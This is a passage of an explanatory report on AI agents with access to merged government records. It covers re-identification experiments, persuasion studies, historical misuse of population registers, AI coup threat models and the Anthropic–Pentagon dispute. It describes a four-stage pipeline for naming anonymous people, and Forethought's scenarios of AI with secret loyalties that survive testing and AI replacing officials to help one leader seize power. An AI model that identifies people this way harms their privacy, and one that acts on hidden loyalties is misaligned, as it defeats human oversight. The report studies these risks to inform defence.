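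The 20-fold figure assumes that the agent prepares the data correctly. *DSAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on 275 data science tasks on real computers, from tidying the data to checking the results. The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 57 percent. Stronger models have come out since, and it would be strange to plan on agents staying bad at this.

A 45-hour delay still matters on an agent's first day. Prepared records let the agent get its answer by Monday lunchtime rather than on Wednesday, by which time somebody may have noticed an unusual number of queries. Running many copies of the agent would shorten the delay.

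All of these figures assume that the agent can eventually get the records. It cannot get some of them by working harder, because they are secret, such as one customer's bank interest, or historical, such as a blood pressure reading from 2009. Others keep changing, so last month's copy of a bank balance is a poor substitute for this afternoon's. All three kinds of record will become more useful as agents improve, because agents will be able to do more with them.

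### Singling out one person in 330 million

Linking accounts for only 200 hours, but it is powerful because it can identify the person behind an anonymous record. The information needed to identify someone is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among the roughly 330 million in the United States takes about 28.3 bits, since 28 halvings are enough for 268 million people and 29 are enough for 537 million.

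A fact that is true of one person in N provides log₂ N bits of information. Sex provides about one bit. If people live to 78, there are some 28,000 possible birth dates, so a full birth date provides almost 15 bits. An average ZIP code has around 25,000 residents, or one American in 13,200, and provides nearly 14 bits. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates that the three together provide 29.7 bits, slightly more than the total needed to identify one American.

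Ordinary descriptions can also narrow a search to a few people. Suppose an agent is looking for a woman of a known age who works as a nurse in a county of 100,000 people, where half the residents are women, one in 100 is a nurse and one in 80 is the right age. If these facts were independent, about six people would fit. The true number is higher because most nurses are women of working age. One more detail, such as her street, would probably identify her.

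Two people can share a ZIP code, sex and birth date, even if those three facts provide enough bits on average to identify someone. An average ZIP code has 25,000 residents, and there are 56,940 possible combinations of sex and birth date. A reader of Cook's site calculated that if the residents were spread evenly across those combinations, each would have about a 64 percent chance of being the only person with theirs.

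In the best-known estimate, Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) used summaries of the 1990 census to calculate that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth probably made 87 percent of Americans unique, or 216 million out of 248 million. The figure was 53 percent with town in place of ZIP code, and 18 percent with county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and corrected the ZIP code figure to 63 percent, which is still most of the population.

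Even when a record fits only one person, finding that person's name takes a second list that includes names. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many states left the last three in the hospital records they released without names, so anyone could match the two. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney later tried this kind of matching on volunteers in a genetics project and named 42 percent of those who had given all three facts.

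A linked government stockpile already contains the second list. The Social Security number on each record supplies all 28 bits, so an agent doesn't need to collect facts that might point to more than one person. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy*, a forum post, makes the same point about phone numbers, email addresses and browser fingerprints, any of which can join one company's database to another's.

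### Would training on government data make one company unbeatable?

An agent can look people up in records it was never trained on. In *DOGE threat*, a March 2025 article, the political scientist Allison Stanger worried that federal data could be used to train AI models. DOGE, then under Elon Musk, had access to at least seven sensitive federal databases, and Musk owned an AI company, xAI. The White House press secretary said that nobody was using the data to train Musk's models. This did not reassure Stanger, partly because some DOGE staff also worked for Musk's companies.

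Stanger compares government databases with what AI companies normally train on, which is mostly text from the public internet. That text records what people say, while the databases record what they did and what happened next, such as a treatment and its outcome, the tax they paid, or the job they took after a training course. The databases also follow the same people for decades and include those who never go online. Stanger argues that a model trained on all this could learn how policies really affect people, find treatments that work where others fail, and forecast markets from the movement of money through the Treasury. Because no competitor could get the same records, she argues, the company that trained the model would have an "almost insurmountable advantage" and could use it to influence society and even elections.

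If only the government knows how a treatment turned out, a company with the government's records should predict such outcomes better than a company without them. *Data Language Models* likewise predicts that learning from tables will help more on private data than on public data, although its tests used public data.

But a rival may not need everyone's records, because a good sample is enough to estimate the broad effects of a policy. A survey's error shrinks only with the square root of its sample size. A representative sample of one million people can estimate a national percentage to within about a tenth of a point, and using 330 million records would add very little precision. One commenter on the privacy post, who had worked on ad targeting, similarly objected that a company can predict your behaviour from people like you, because most people fall into groups. Whole-population data is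 still much better for studying rare diseases, small towns and named individuals, and Stanger is right that samples taken from the internet miss some people.

It is also hard to learn from records what causes what. Patients who get the most aggressive treatment are often the sickest, so a model trained on their outcomes may wrongly identify the treatment as a cause of death. Researchers can correct for this only if they know what to correct for, and they can't learn that from more records of the same kind. TechTarget's *Why more data will not deliver AI data readiness* describes a related problem in business, where companies that spent years collecting data have found that their agents lack definitions and context. Its sources mostly sell products that supply these, but Anthropic's jump from 21 to 95 percent also supports their claim.

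Stanger's argument also requires that only one company have access to the records. That depends on politics, because a government could give rivals access too, or give it to no one. The advantage might be very large in a few fields, such as predicting medical costs or spotting tax fraud, but Stanger offers no evidence that it would make a model better at everything else.

### When the records are bad

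Prepared data lets an agent answer quickly, whether or not the data is right. Stanger describes government records as audited and reliable, and they probably are compared with social media, but they still contain plenty of mistakes. For example, Social Security had missed a Louisiana voter's citizenship.

Some records become outdated because people move house, companies close, and officials change what a code means. Written guidance becomes outdated too. In the month after Anthropic launched its system, accuracy fell from about 95 percent to about 65 percent because the guidance described tables that had since changed. The company corrected this by requiring its engineers to update the guidance whenever they changed a table.

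Some records are wrong from the start. At OpenAI, use of one product feature appeared to drop in December 2025 because a logging fault had been undercounting it since mid-November. The company's agent worked this out because it could read internal messages and documents. With only the table, it would probably have reported a decline.

Mismatched records may be the hardest to catch, because a bad join looks just like a good one. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without specifying which rows matched, and got a table of 25 rows instead of five. Another lost a year of data in a join and carried on. Yan and colleagues also examined 580 runs in which one data analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (70 percent), the agent gave a normal-looking answer with no sign of an error.

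Automatic checks help with some of these errors. Yan and colleagues built a system that blocks suspicious joins before they run, and it gave 289 such answers on the same tasks, compared with 405. Mistakes in combining and reshaping data fell by more than two thirds as a share of delivered answers. Choosing the wrong data remained the most common error and hardly declined. Anthropic has a second agent challenge each draft answer, which raised accuracy by 6 percent but made answers take 72 percent longer. The company says it has no robust solution for answers that are wrong but plausible.

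Errors also build up as an institution links more tables. In a hypothetical case where five tables are each correct for about 98 percent of people and the errors are independent, all five are correct for only about 90 percent. Preparation can hide this problem, because a clerk who types in a smudged digit may know it was a guess, while an agent reading the finished database sees an ordinary number. Confidence scores like those in the IRS tagging pilot are one way to keep such doubts attached to the data, though the pilot's scores concern what kind of data a column holds rather than whether each entry is true.

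How much this limits an agent depends on what it is used for. A thief with 1,000 stolen account numbers can still profit if only 900 of them work. But if a benefits office cuts off 1,000 families for fraud, 100 of them wrongly, it seriously harms those 100.

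## What have experiments measured?

The thief mostly wants an agent with high recall, while the benefits office needs one with high precision. An agent can usually raise its precision by not answering when it is unsure, but this lowers its recall, so a recall figure means little without the precision figure that goes with it.

Researchers have tested whether data helps AI systems identify anonymous people, answer questions from an institution's documents, and persuade people. It helps a great deal with the first two tasks. For persuasion, the largest experiment found only a small gain from personal data, and a well-known positive result became weaker in September 2026 when its authors corrected an error.

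### Naming the person behind an anonymous profile

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much effort it takes to identify people who write online under invented names, now that an AI agent can do the work. Many of these people assume that nobody will make the effort.

Researchers collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities could be checked. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and web links. An agent with web search then read the summary and tried to name the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, for a precision of 90 percent, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours.

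The agent did worse with people who had given less away. Among 25 academics on Reddit, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people from a Reddit forum about software careers, it named only nine correctly and one wrongly, probably because many of them discussed software work in general and never mentioned an employer or a project. It also named nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. (Nobody has an answer key for those interviews, so Lermen and colleagues checked the names by hand and rejected two others.)

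With a live web search, it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches people between two fixed databases, which is also closer to what an agent would do with a stockpile. It works in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads what a person has written and lists the facts that could help to identify them, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
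2. Search: another model turns each list into an embedding, a long row of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Software then finds the candidates whose numbers are closest, which is cheap even with millions of candidates.
3. Reason: a language model reads the closest candidates, up to 100 of them, and picks the likeliest one or none. In the main test, a stronger model then checks the choice.
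4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, and the user decides how high the score must be before the system names anyone.

Suppose a forum user has mentioned a physics degree and some beehives, and has complained about commuting to Leeds. The search stage might return a hundred physics graduates in Yorkshire. The reasoning stage can then match the beehives to one of them and rule out another who moved away before the complaints began.

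Researchers could match databases long before language models. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, but their method needs facts organized in a table. Lermen and colleagues adapted it by recording which of 332 attributes each person had, such as a particular employer or programming language. Rarer attributes count for more. An attribute that c people share gets a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so one that ten people share counts almost four times as much as one shared by 10,000. The score for two profiles is the total weight of the attributes they share, divided by the total weight of the attributes that either of them has.

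The main test was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The table shows how many of the 987 each method found when 90 or 99 percent of its answers had to be right.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and reason | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning stage doubles recall at 90 percent precision and increases it tenfold at 99 percent. The search stage already finds many of the right people but can't reliably distinguish them from people who only look similar. Reasoning makes that distinction more reliably, so it would matter more to the benefits office, which needs higher precision, than to the thief.

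A few extra mistakes would change the 45.1 percent figure a lot, because it rests on about 445 correct names and only four or five wrong ones. In a test of different pool sizes, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0 percent at the same precision and with the same 89,000 candidates. "A third to a half" is probably as exact as an estimate should be, and either figure is hundreds of times better than the classical method's.

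Lermen and colleagues also warn that their test profiles are easier to identify than most. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and probably wrote more freely than someone who is. They expect recall to be lower in real use, but see no reason for a careful system to make more wrong guesses about ordinary people. Even if they are right, precision would fall. With the same 25 mistakes but half as many correct matches, the web agent would have had a precision of 82 percent instead of 90.

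### What happens as the stockpile grows?

A bigger database contains more people who resemble the one an agent is looking for. Lermen and colleagues measured this by repeating the LinkedIn test with smaller and larger groups of candidates, and then extended the trend to groups they couldn't test. These are the recall figures at 90 percent precision:

| Candidates | Search only | Search and reasoning |
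|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
| 100 million (projected) | 0% | 27.4% |

With N candidates, the fitted line for the full system is 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N, so each tenfold increase in candidates lowers the result by about nine percentage points. Extending the line to the 330 million people in the United States gives about 23 percent. That population is nearly 4,000 times the size of the largest group tested, and the trend may not hold at that scale, but a large population alone doesn't seem to give people much protection.

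A stockpile can also grow by holding more about each person, and this has the opposite effect, making people easier to match across datasets. Lermen and colleagues tried to match the posts of 9,781 Reddit users in a large general film forum to the same users' posts in smaller specialist ones, using only the films mentioned, the users' apparent ratings and the dates. This mostly failed, with recall of 8.5 percent at 90 percent precision and 2.8 percent at 99 percent. But at 90 percent precision, recall rose from 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned just one film in both places to 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

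Going from one shared film to ten or more added 45 points, while going from 1,000 candidates to 89,000 took away 13. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different people and different facts, but it suggests that merging two agencies' records about the same people would make those people much easier to identify, and that adding a million strangers would make it only slightly harder. If both agencies hold Social Security numbers, they can join their records using those numbers alone. The four stages matter for text that carries no such number, such as complaints, case notes and forum posts.

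The tests so far also assume that the person is somewhere in the database. In real use they often aren't, and a system may then name the nearest stranger. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of the people sought who are in the database. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to someone else. F is the share of people not in the database whom it matches to someone. Suppose T is 50 percent, M is 2 percent and F is 1 percent. If everyone sought is in the database, precision, the share of matches that are correct, is 96 percent. If only one in 100 is there, precision drops to 33 percent, because false matches for the other 99 outnumber the correct ones.

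Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find about 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is hard to believe because it requires fewer than about one false match per million people without a match, and their test included only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate. A national database mostly avoids the problem because nearly everyone an agent might look for is in it. This coverage may be a bigger advantage than the number of records.

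### How much comes from the data, and how much from the model?

An AI system might recognise someone from its training rather than from anything it looks up. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) distinguished these cases by running the same models with and without web search. They had a language model write 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on a real person who had described themselves in a public Reddit forum. Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked the models to name the person behind each interview.

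Without search, three models whose weights anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named between 15 and 28 percent of the subjects from memory. With search, the five best of the 15 set-ups, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, each named 47 or 48 percent. Taking away the data therefore reduces this ability considerably, but the models can still name a worrying share of the subjects.

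Wen and Li also examined the agents' search queries. In some cases, an agent already had the right name and searched to confirm it. When Wen and Li removed search in these cases, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash still got about 80 percent right. In other cases, the agent first found the name in a search result, and without search the two models got only 25 and 18 percent right. So in most cases of this second kind, the capability was latent until the models could search.

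When a page naming the subject appeared in the search results, the agents gave the right name 91 percent of the time, but even the best set-up found such a page for only 53 percent of the subjects. Better search over better-organised records should therefore help more than better reasoning.

Removing names from the text gave little protection. Wen and Li ran a standard masking tool on 143 of the interviews whose subjects at least one agent had identified, and at least one agent still named the subject in 85 percent of them. Instructing the agents not to identify anyone worked better and cut average accuracy from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it.

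The subjects all had public web pages, so these rates don't apply to the whole population. Wen and Li also tried to identify people from 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published. Using mostly a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, they found only 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4 percent of the interviews. A stronger agent might find more, but most people probably either say too little in an interview to be identified or have left too little online to match it with.

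### Answering questions from an institution's files

Most agents with access to a stockpile will work on ordinary questions. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test by the data company Databricks, comes close to comparing how well agents answer such questions with and without a stockpile. It has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletin, which has been published since 1939 and contains some 26 million numbers across 89,000 pages. Leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google correctly answered less than 5 percent of the questions from memory and less than 12 percent with access to the web. When Databricks gave agents the files, the agents correctly answered an average of 34.1 percent.

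The web agents rarely found much of what they needed, though in principle they could have, because the bulletins are public. Even a record that has been public for decades can be of little use to an agent until someone puts it where the agent can search it.

Databricks also converted the pages into structured text with its own software, which improved scores by an average of 16.1 percent. Applied to the 34.1 percent average, that is five or six points, while getting the files in the first place was worth at least 22. This fits the earlier argument that agents can increasingly prepare data for themselves but can't make up records they don't have. (Databricks sells the conversion software, so it had a reason to hope for a bigger number.)

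*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a messier archive of 9,664 real workplace documents from the web, divided into eight fields such as law, health and finance. Each of the 362 questions needs facts from several files. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4 percent correctly. The weakest, the small Qwen3.5-9B, answered 3.0 percent correctly with the same files, so a weak agent gains little from a stockpile.

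These scores understate what the agents can do in an ordinary office. Guo and colleagues removed every question that three models had all solved, then tested one of those models, GPT-5.5, on the rest. Stronger models have also come out since.

Guo and colleagues gave the agent only the collection that each question was about, so the test doesn't show whether merging an institution's files would help. Merging should help with questions that need records from two departments, but it also gives the agent more irrelevant files to search.

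### Does personal data make an AI more persuasive?

The answer to a question about Treasury figures is somewhere in the files, but even a very long file may not contain what would change a particular person's mind.

An early experiment seemed to show that personal data helps a lot with persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

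When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

To learn what the data adds, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The estimate is a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9 percent to an increase of 127.6 percent. The experiment was too small to tell whether the data helped a great deal or not at all.

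A much larger study found a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the person's current opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about each person, such as age and party.
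- They trained a second model to choose, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, using personal data moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. For comparison, a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.3.

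The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares an AI that has personal data with humans who lack it, so it doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with and without personal data. A benefit as small as theirs would also fall well within Salvi and colleagues' wide interval. The format may matter too, because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while Hackenburg and colleagues let their models write at length. A model with room for only one argument might gain more from data that helps it choose that argument, though neither study tested this.

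Other results are mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting and cites a 2024 study in which messages that matched a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments with charity appeals, and personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Appeals that used the wrong personal details consistently did worse than generic ones, so a persuader whose stockpiled data contains many errors might do better with generic appeals.

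More detailed data and more time may not make much difference either. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots had a summary of a long personal survey, some had a memory of earlier conversations, and some had no information about the person. Over the week, people changed their views of how competent, useful and close the chatbot was, mainly because they kept talking to it. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves, which could matter to someone who wants to collect more data. But the researchers weren't trying to change anyone's opinions, so their study provides little evidence about persuasion itself.

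AI can be very persuasive without stored data about its audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. In a separate test, an AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral conversation, by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

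These experiments did not vary what the AI knew about each person. The best explanation from them for the AI's advantage is the amount of information it can put into a conversation. With no limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

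A propagandist with a national stockpile would therefore probably gain little by mentioning your age and party in an argument about immigration. But none of these studies gave an AI anyone's debts, medical history or private messages, which might reveal much better ways to put pressure on a person. The studies also tested persuasion only on people the researchers had already recruited. A stockpile could help to choose whom to contact, and picking out 10,000 undecided voters might matter more than wording each message slightly better.

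Fraud may also depend more on personal details than politics does, because a scammer mainly has to sound like the victim's bank or employer. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents gathered public information about people and used it to write scam emails. People clicked on the links about as often as they did in emails written by human experts. The study shows that agents can do both the research and the writing, but not how much the research improved the emails.

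### Which uses have the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for answering questions from an institution's records. *OfficeQA Pro* varied only the models' access to data, and every question had one checkable answer. Scores were nearly three times as high when models had the documents as when they had web access, even though the documents were public. The gain could be larger for private records, since a web search would presumably find almost none of them. Anthropic's internal tests of written guidance also support this use, though both companies were testing their own products.

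Experiments by Lermen and colleagues and by Wen and Li found large effects in identifying people from what they have written. The two groups studied different people with different methods, and checked most of their results against known identities. It is less certain how far the results extend beyond people who have left long public trails, and 43 matches in 1,250 real interviews is a reason for caution.

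The evidence is weakest for persuasion with personal data, despite the huge number of participants. It shows fairly clearly that a handful of demographic facts adds little to persuasiveness, but it does not establish how much a detailed file on a person would add.

None of these experiments gave a frontier agent a merged national database, and it is hard to predict how an agent would perform with one. Identifying people would probably be much easier than in the tests above, since the records would already include names and a shared ID number. Finding the right table could be harder, because the database would be far larger than the archives tested.

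## How could stockpiles contribute to a catastrophe?

Governments have several times used ordinary records, kept in card indexes and on punched cards, against the people listed in them. These cases are the closest thing to evidence of what a national database could add to large-scale harm. They are also evidence that its contribution would be limited, because many other things also had to go wrong each time.

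A catastrophe here means harm to a very large number of people that is hard to undo, such as mass persecution or the lasting loss of elected government. A stockpile could contribute if its lawful holder changes purpose or is replaced, if an outsider steals it, or if an AI agent with access to it pursues goals that nobody authorised. (Records about people would add much less to some other catastrophes, such as a pandemic.)

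### When the lawful holder changes

Harm by a lawful holder takes four steps:

1. An institution collects records for an ordinary purpose, and people answer honestly because they have no reason to lie.
2. A new government takes over the records, or the old one finds a new use for them.
3. Officials search the records for members of a group or for particular opponents.
4. Police, soldiers or clerks act on what the search finds.

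The data makes the search quick and thorough. A catastrophe would also require someone with a motive, courts that fail to stop the search, and enough people who cooperate in making the arrests.

The Netherlands had some of the best population registers in Europe when Germany invaded in 1940. Each municipality kept a card for every resident that included the person's religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did, and the Germans classed some 140,000 of them as fully Jewish. Staying off the new list was dangerous, since officials could check it against the older cards. The Germans and their helpers killed about 102,000 of the 140,000, or 73 percent.

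In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson compare this with death rates of about 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France, and partly attribute the difference to the Dutch registers. Other historians give the registers less weight. Marnix Croes found in 2006 that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although they all used the same registration system. Croes points instead to how hard the local German police hunted for people in hiding. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the Netherlands with its neighbours, stress that the German police there had unusual freedom to act and that organised help with hiding came late.

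In France, the Paris police also had lists, but in July 1942 they set out with about 27,000 index cards and arrested only about 13,000 people, partly because word of the raid had leaked. The Dutch registers probably raised the death toll, but nobody can say by how much. Resistance fighters in Amsterdam evidently thought the cards mattered, because they set fire to the city's registry in March 1943, eight months after the deportation trains started running.

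The 1940 US census recorded everyone's race. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau counted residents of Japanese ancestry by small area, down to the block in some cities, and gave the counts to the army. The army then removed about 120,000 people from the West Coast and held them in camps. Around two thirds were US citizens. In its final report, the army named the census as its most important source of information before the removal.

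For decades the Census Bureau said it had given out only totals, never names. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson published documents showing that in 1943 it gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. This was legal because Congress had suspended the confidentiality of the census in 1942. The government now argues similarly that a 1996 immigration law overrides the Privacy Act for SAVE, the citizenship-checking system.

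The effect of the census counts is less clear. The army posted notices telling families to report, and nearly all of them did. The same census covered Hawaii, where more than a third of the population had Japanese ancestry. Yet the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 people there, largely because the islands could not have functioned without workers of Japanese ancestry. A federal commission concluded in 1983 that prejudice, war hysteria and poor political leadership had caused the removal. On that view, the census made the operation easier to plan but did little to cause it.

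The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and within days controlled Afghan databases that foreign governments had paid for. One was the army and police payroll system, built partly to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who didn't exist. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *MIT Technology Review* that it held about half a million records, with some 40 details on each person, including a favourite fruit and the names of relatives. Other systems held fingerprints and iris scans, which people can't change.

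The United Nations mission in Afghanistan had counted at least 218 unlawful killings of former officials and members of the security forces by mid-2023. It isn't known how many of the victims the Taliban found through a database, because they could also have learned who had served from neighbours or captured paper files. The Afghan case is therefore stronger evidence of how quickly a new regime can inherit prepared data than of how useful the data proved to be.

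### What AI changes for a government

In all these cases people did the searching and the arresting, and a government that asks too much of them risks leaks, delays and refusals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this restraint. It argues that even a dictator needs soldiers to obey and civil servants to turn up for work, but that advanced AI could do those jobs and be loyal to a single person.

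Forethought also warns that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that survive testing, so an army could buy robots that obey someone else. It warns too that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons faster than anyone could respond. In one Forethought scenario, a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch and tells them to put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, AI replaces them, and the courts allow this.

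A loyal workforce would need records for much of what Forethought fears in government, such as surveillance and the targeting of political opponents. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a Windows on Theory blog post by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives the IRS as an example. East Germany's secret police had full-time staff and also used about one percent of the population as informants. If AI agents replaced the staff of the IRS, the agency's leaders could open tax investigations into their enemies on a large scale without recruiting anybody.

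An agent might take part in persecution without knowing it, even if it behaves well in each task. An agent ordered to audit one restaurant owner sees a tax return with some odd deductions, which may be enough to justify the audit. It can't see that every name on that week's list belongs to a donor to the opposition. A human auditor might notice the pattern because, as the post points out, they go home and read the news.

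A government that replaced its staff with AI agents would probably lose less protection than one would like to think. Dutch officials mostly kept the registers running under the occupation, and the American census staff produced their tables promptly. The resignations at the Social Security Administration didn't stop a new acting head from giving DOGE access. But the public at least learns from resignations that something is happening, and it would lose that warning with AI agents, which don't resign.

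Developers could train agents to refuse unlawful orders, and an agent that refuses reliably might be a better safeguard than an official who could be frightened into complying. Forethought recommends this training, along with audits for secret loyalties and a rule that governments buy critical AI systems from several suppliers, but it concedes that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of these protections along the way. Forethought's full scenario requires AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as military strategy, but politically motivated tax audits do not. According to the blog post, models in early 2026 could already do much of the IRS's work, or were close to it.

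### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to let customers use its model for certain purposes. In early 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies that it would sign only contracts that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's case on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but powerful AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with this problem, known as the aggregation problem.

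Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). He called the demand to use Anthropic's AI for all lawful purposes a "simple, common-sense request" that would keep the company from endangering military operations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

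Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, told Pirate Wires (2026) that domestic surveillance is the business of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and that nobody can list in advance every exception a department of three million people might need. He also said it was "sort of nuts" for an AI company to forbid the Pentagon from acquiring bulk data when AI companies themselves buy databases and copy the internet on a huge scale.

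That is a fair point about consistency, but a company that trains a model on someone's web history can't arrest them. Michael's point about exceptions is better. Anthropic's terms would have made a private company the judge of some military uses, and officials said they feared that Anthropic might withdraw its software during an operation. Anthropic denied having suggested that it would.

The two sides' public statements disagreed more about what the word "lawful" excludes than about mass surveillance. A contract for all lawful uses excludes mass surveillance that is already illegal, but allows buying location data and having an AI analyse it if that is legal. The law seems closer to Anthropic's description. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT in support of Anthropic, argues that no statute stops agencies from buying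 data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain.

The talks also finally broke down over bulk data, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reports in the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic*. Michael wanted permission to collect and process commercial data on Americans, including location data and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use its models on classified material gathered under the foreign intelligence surveillance law in return for a binding promise not to collect or process the commercial data, but the Pentagon refused.

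On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign companies. Formal notice followed on March 4. The same day, Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here" to agreeing on wording, according to a court filing that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes.

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, under two statutes, and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August a California judge found the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block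 work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

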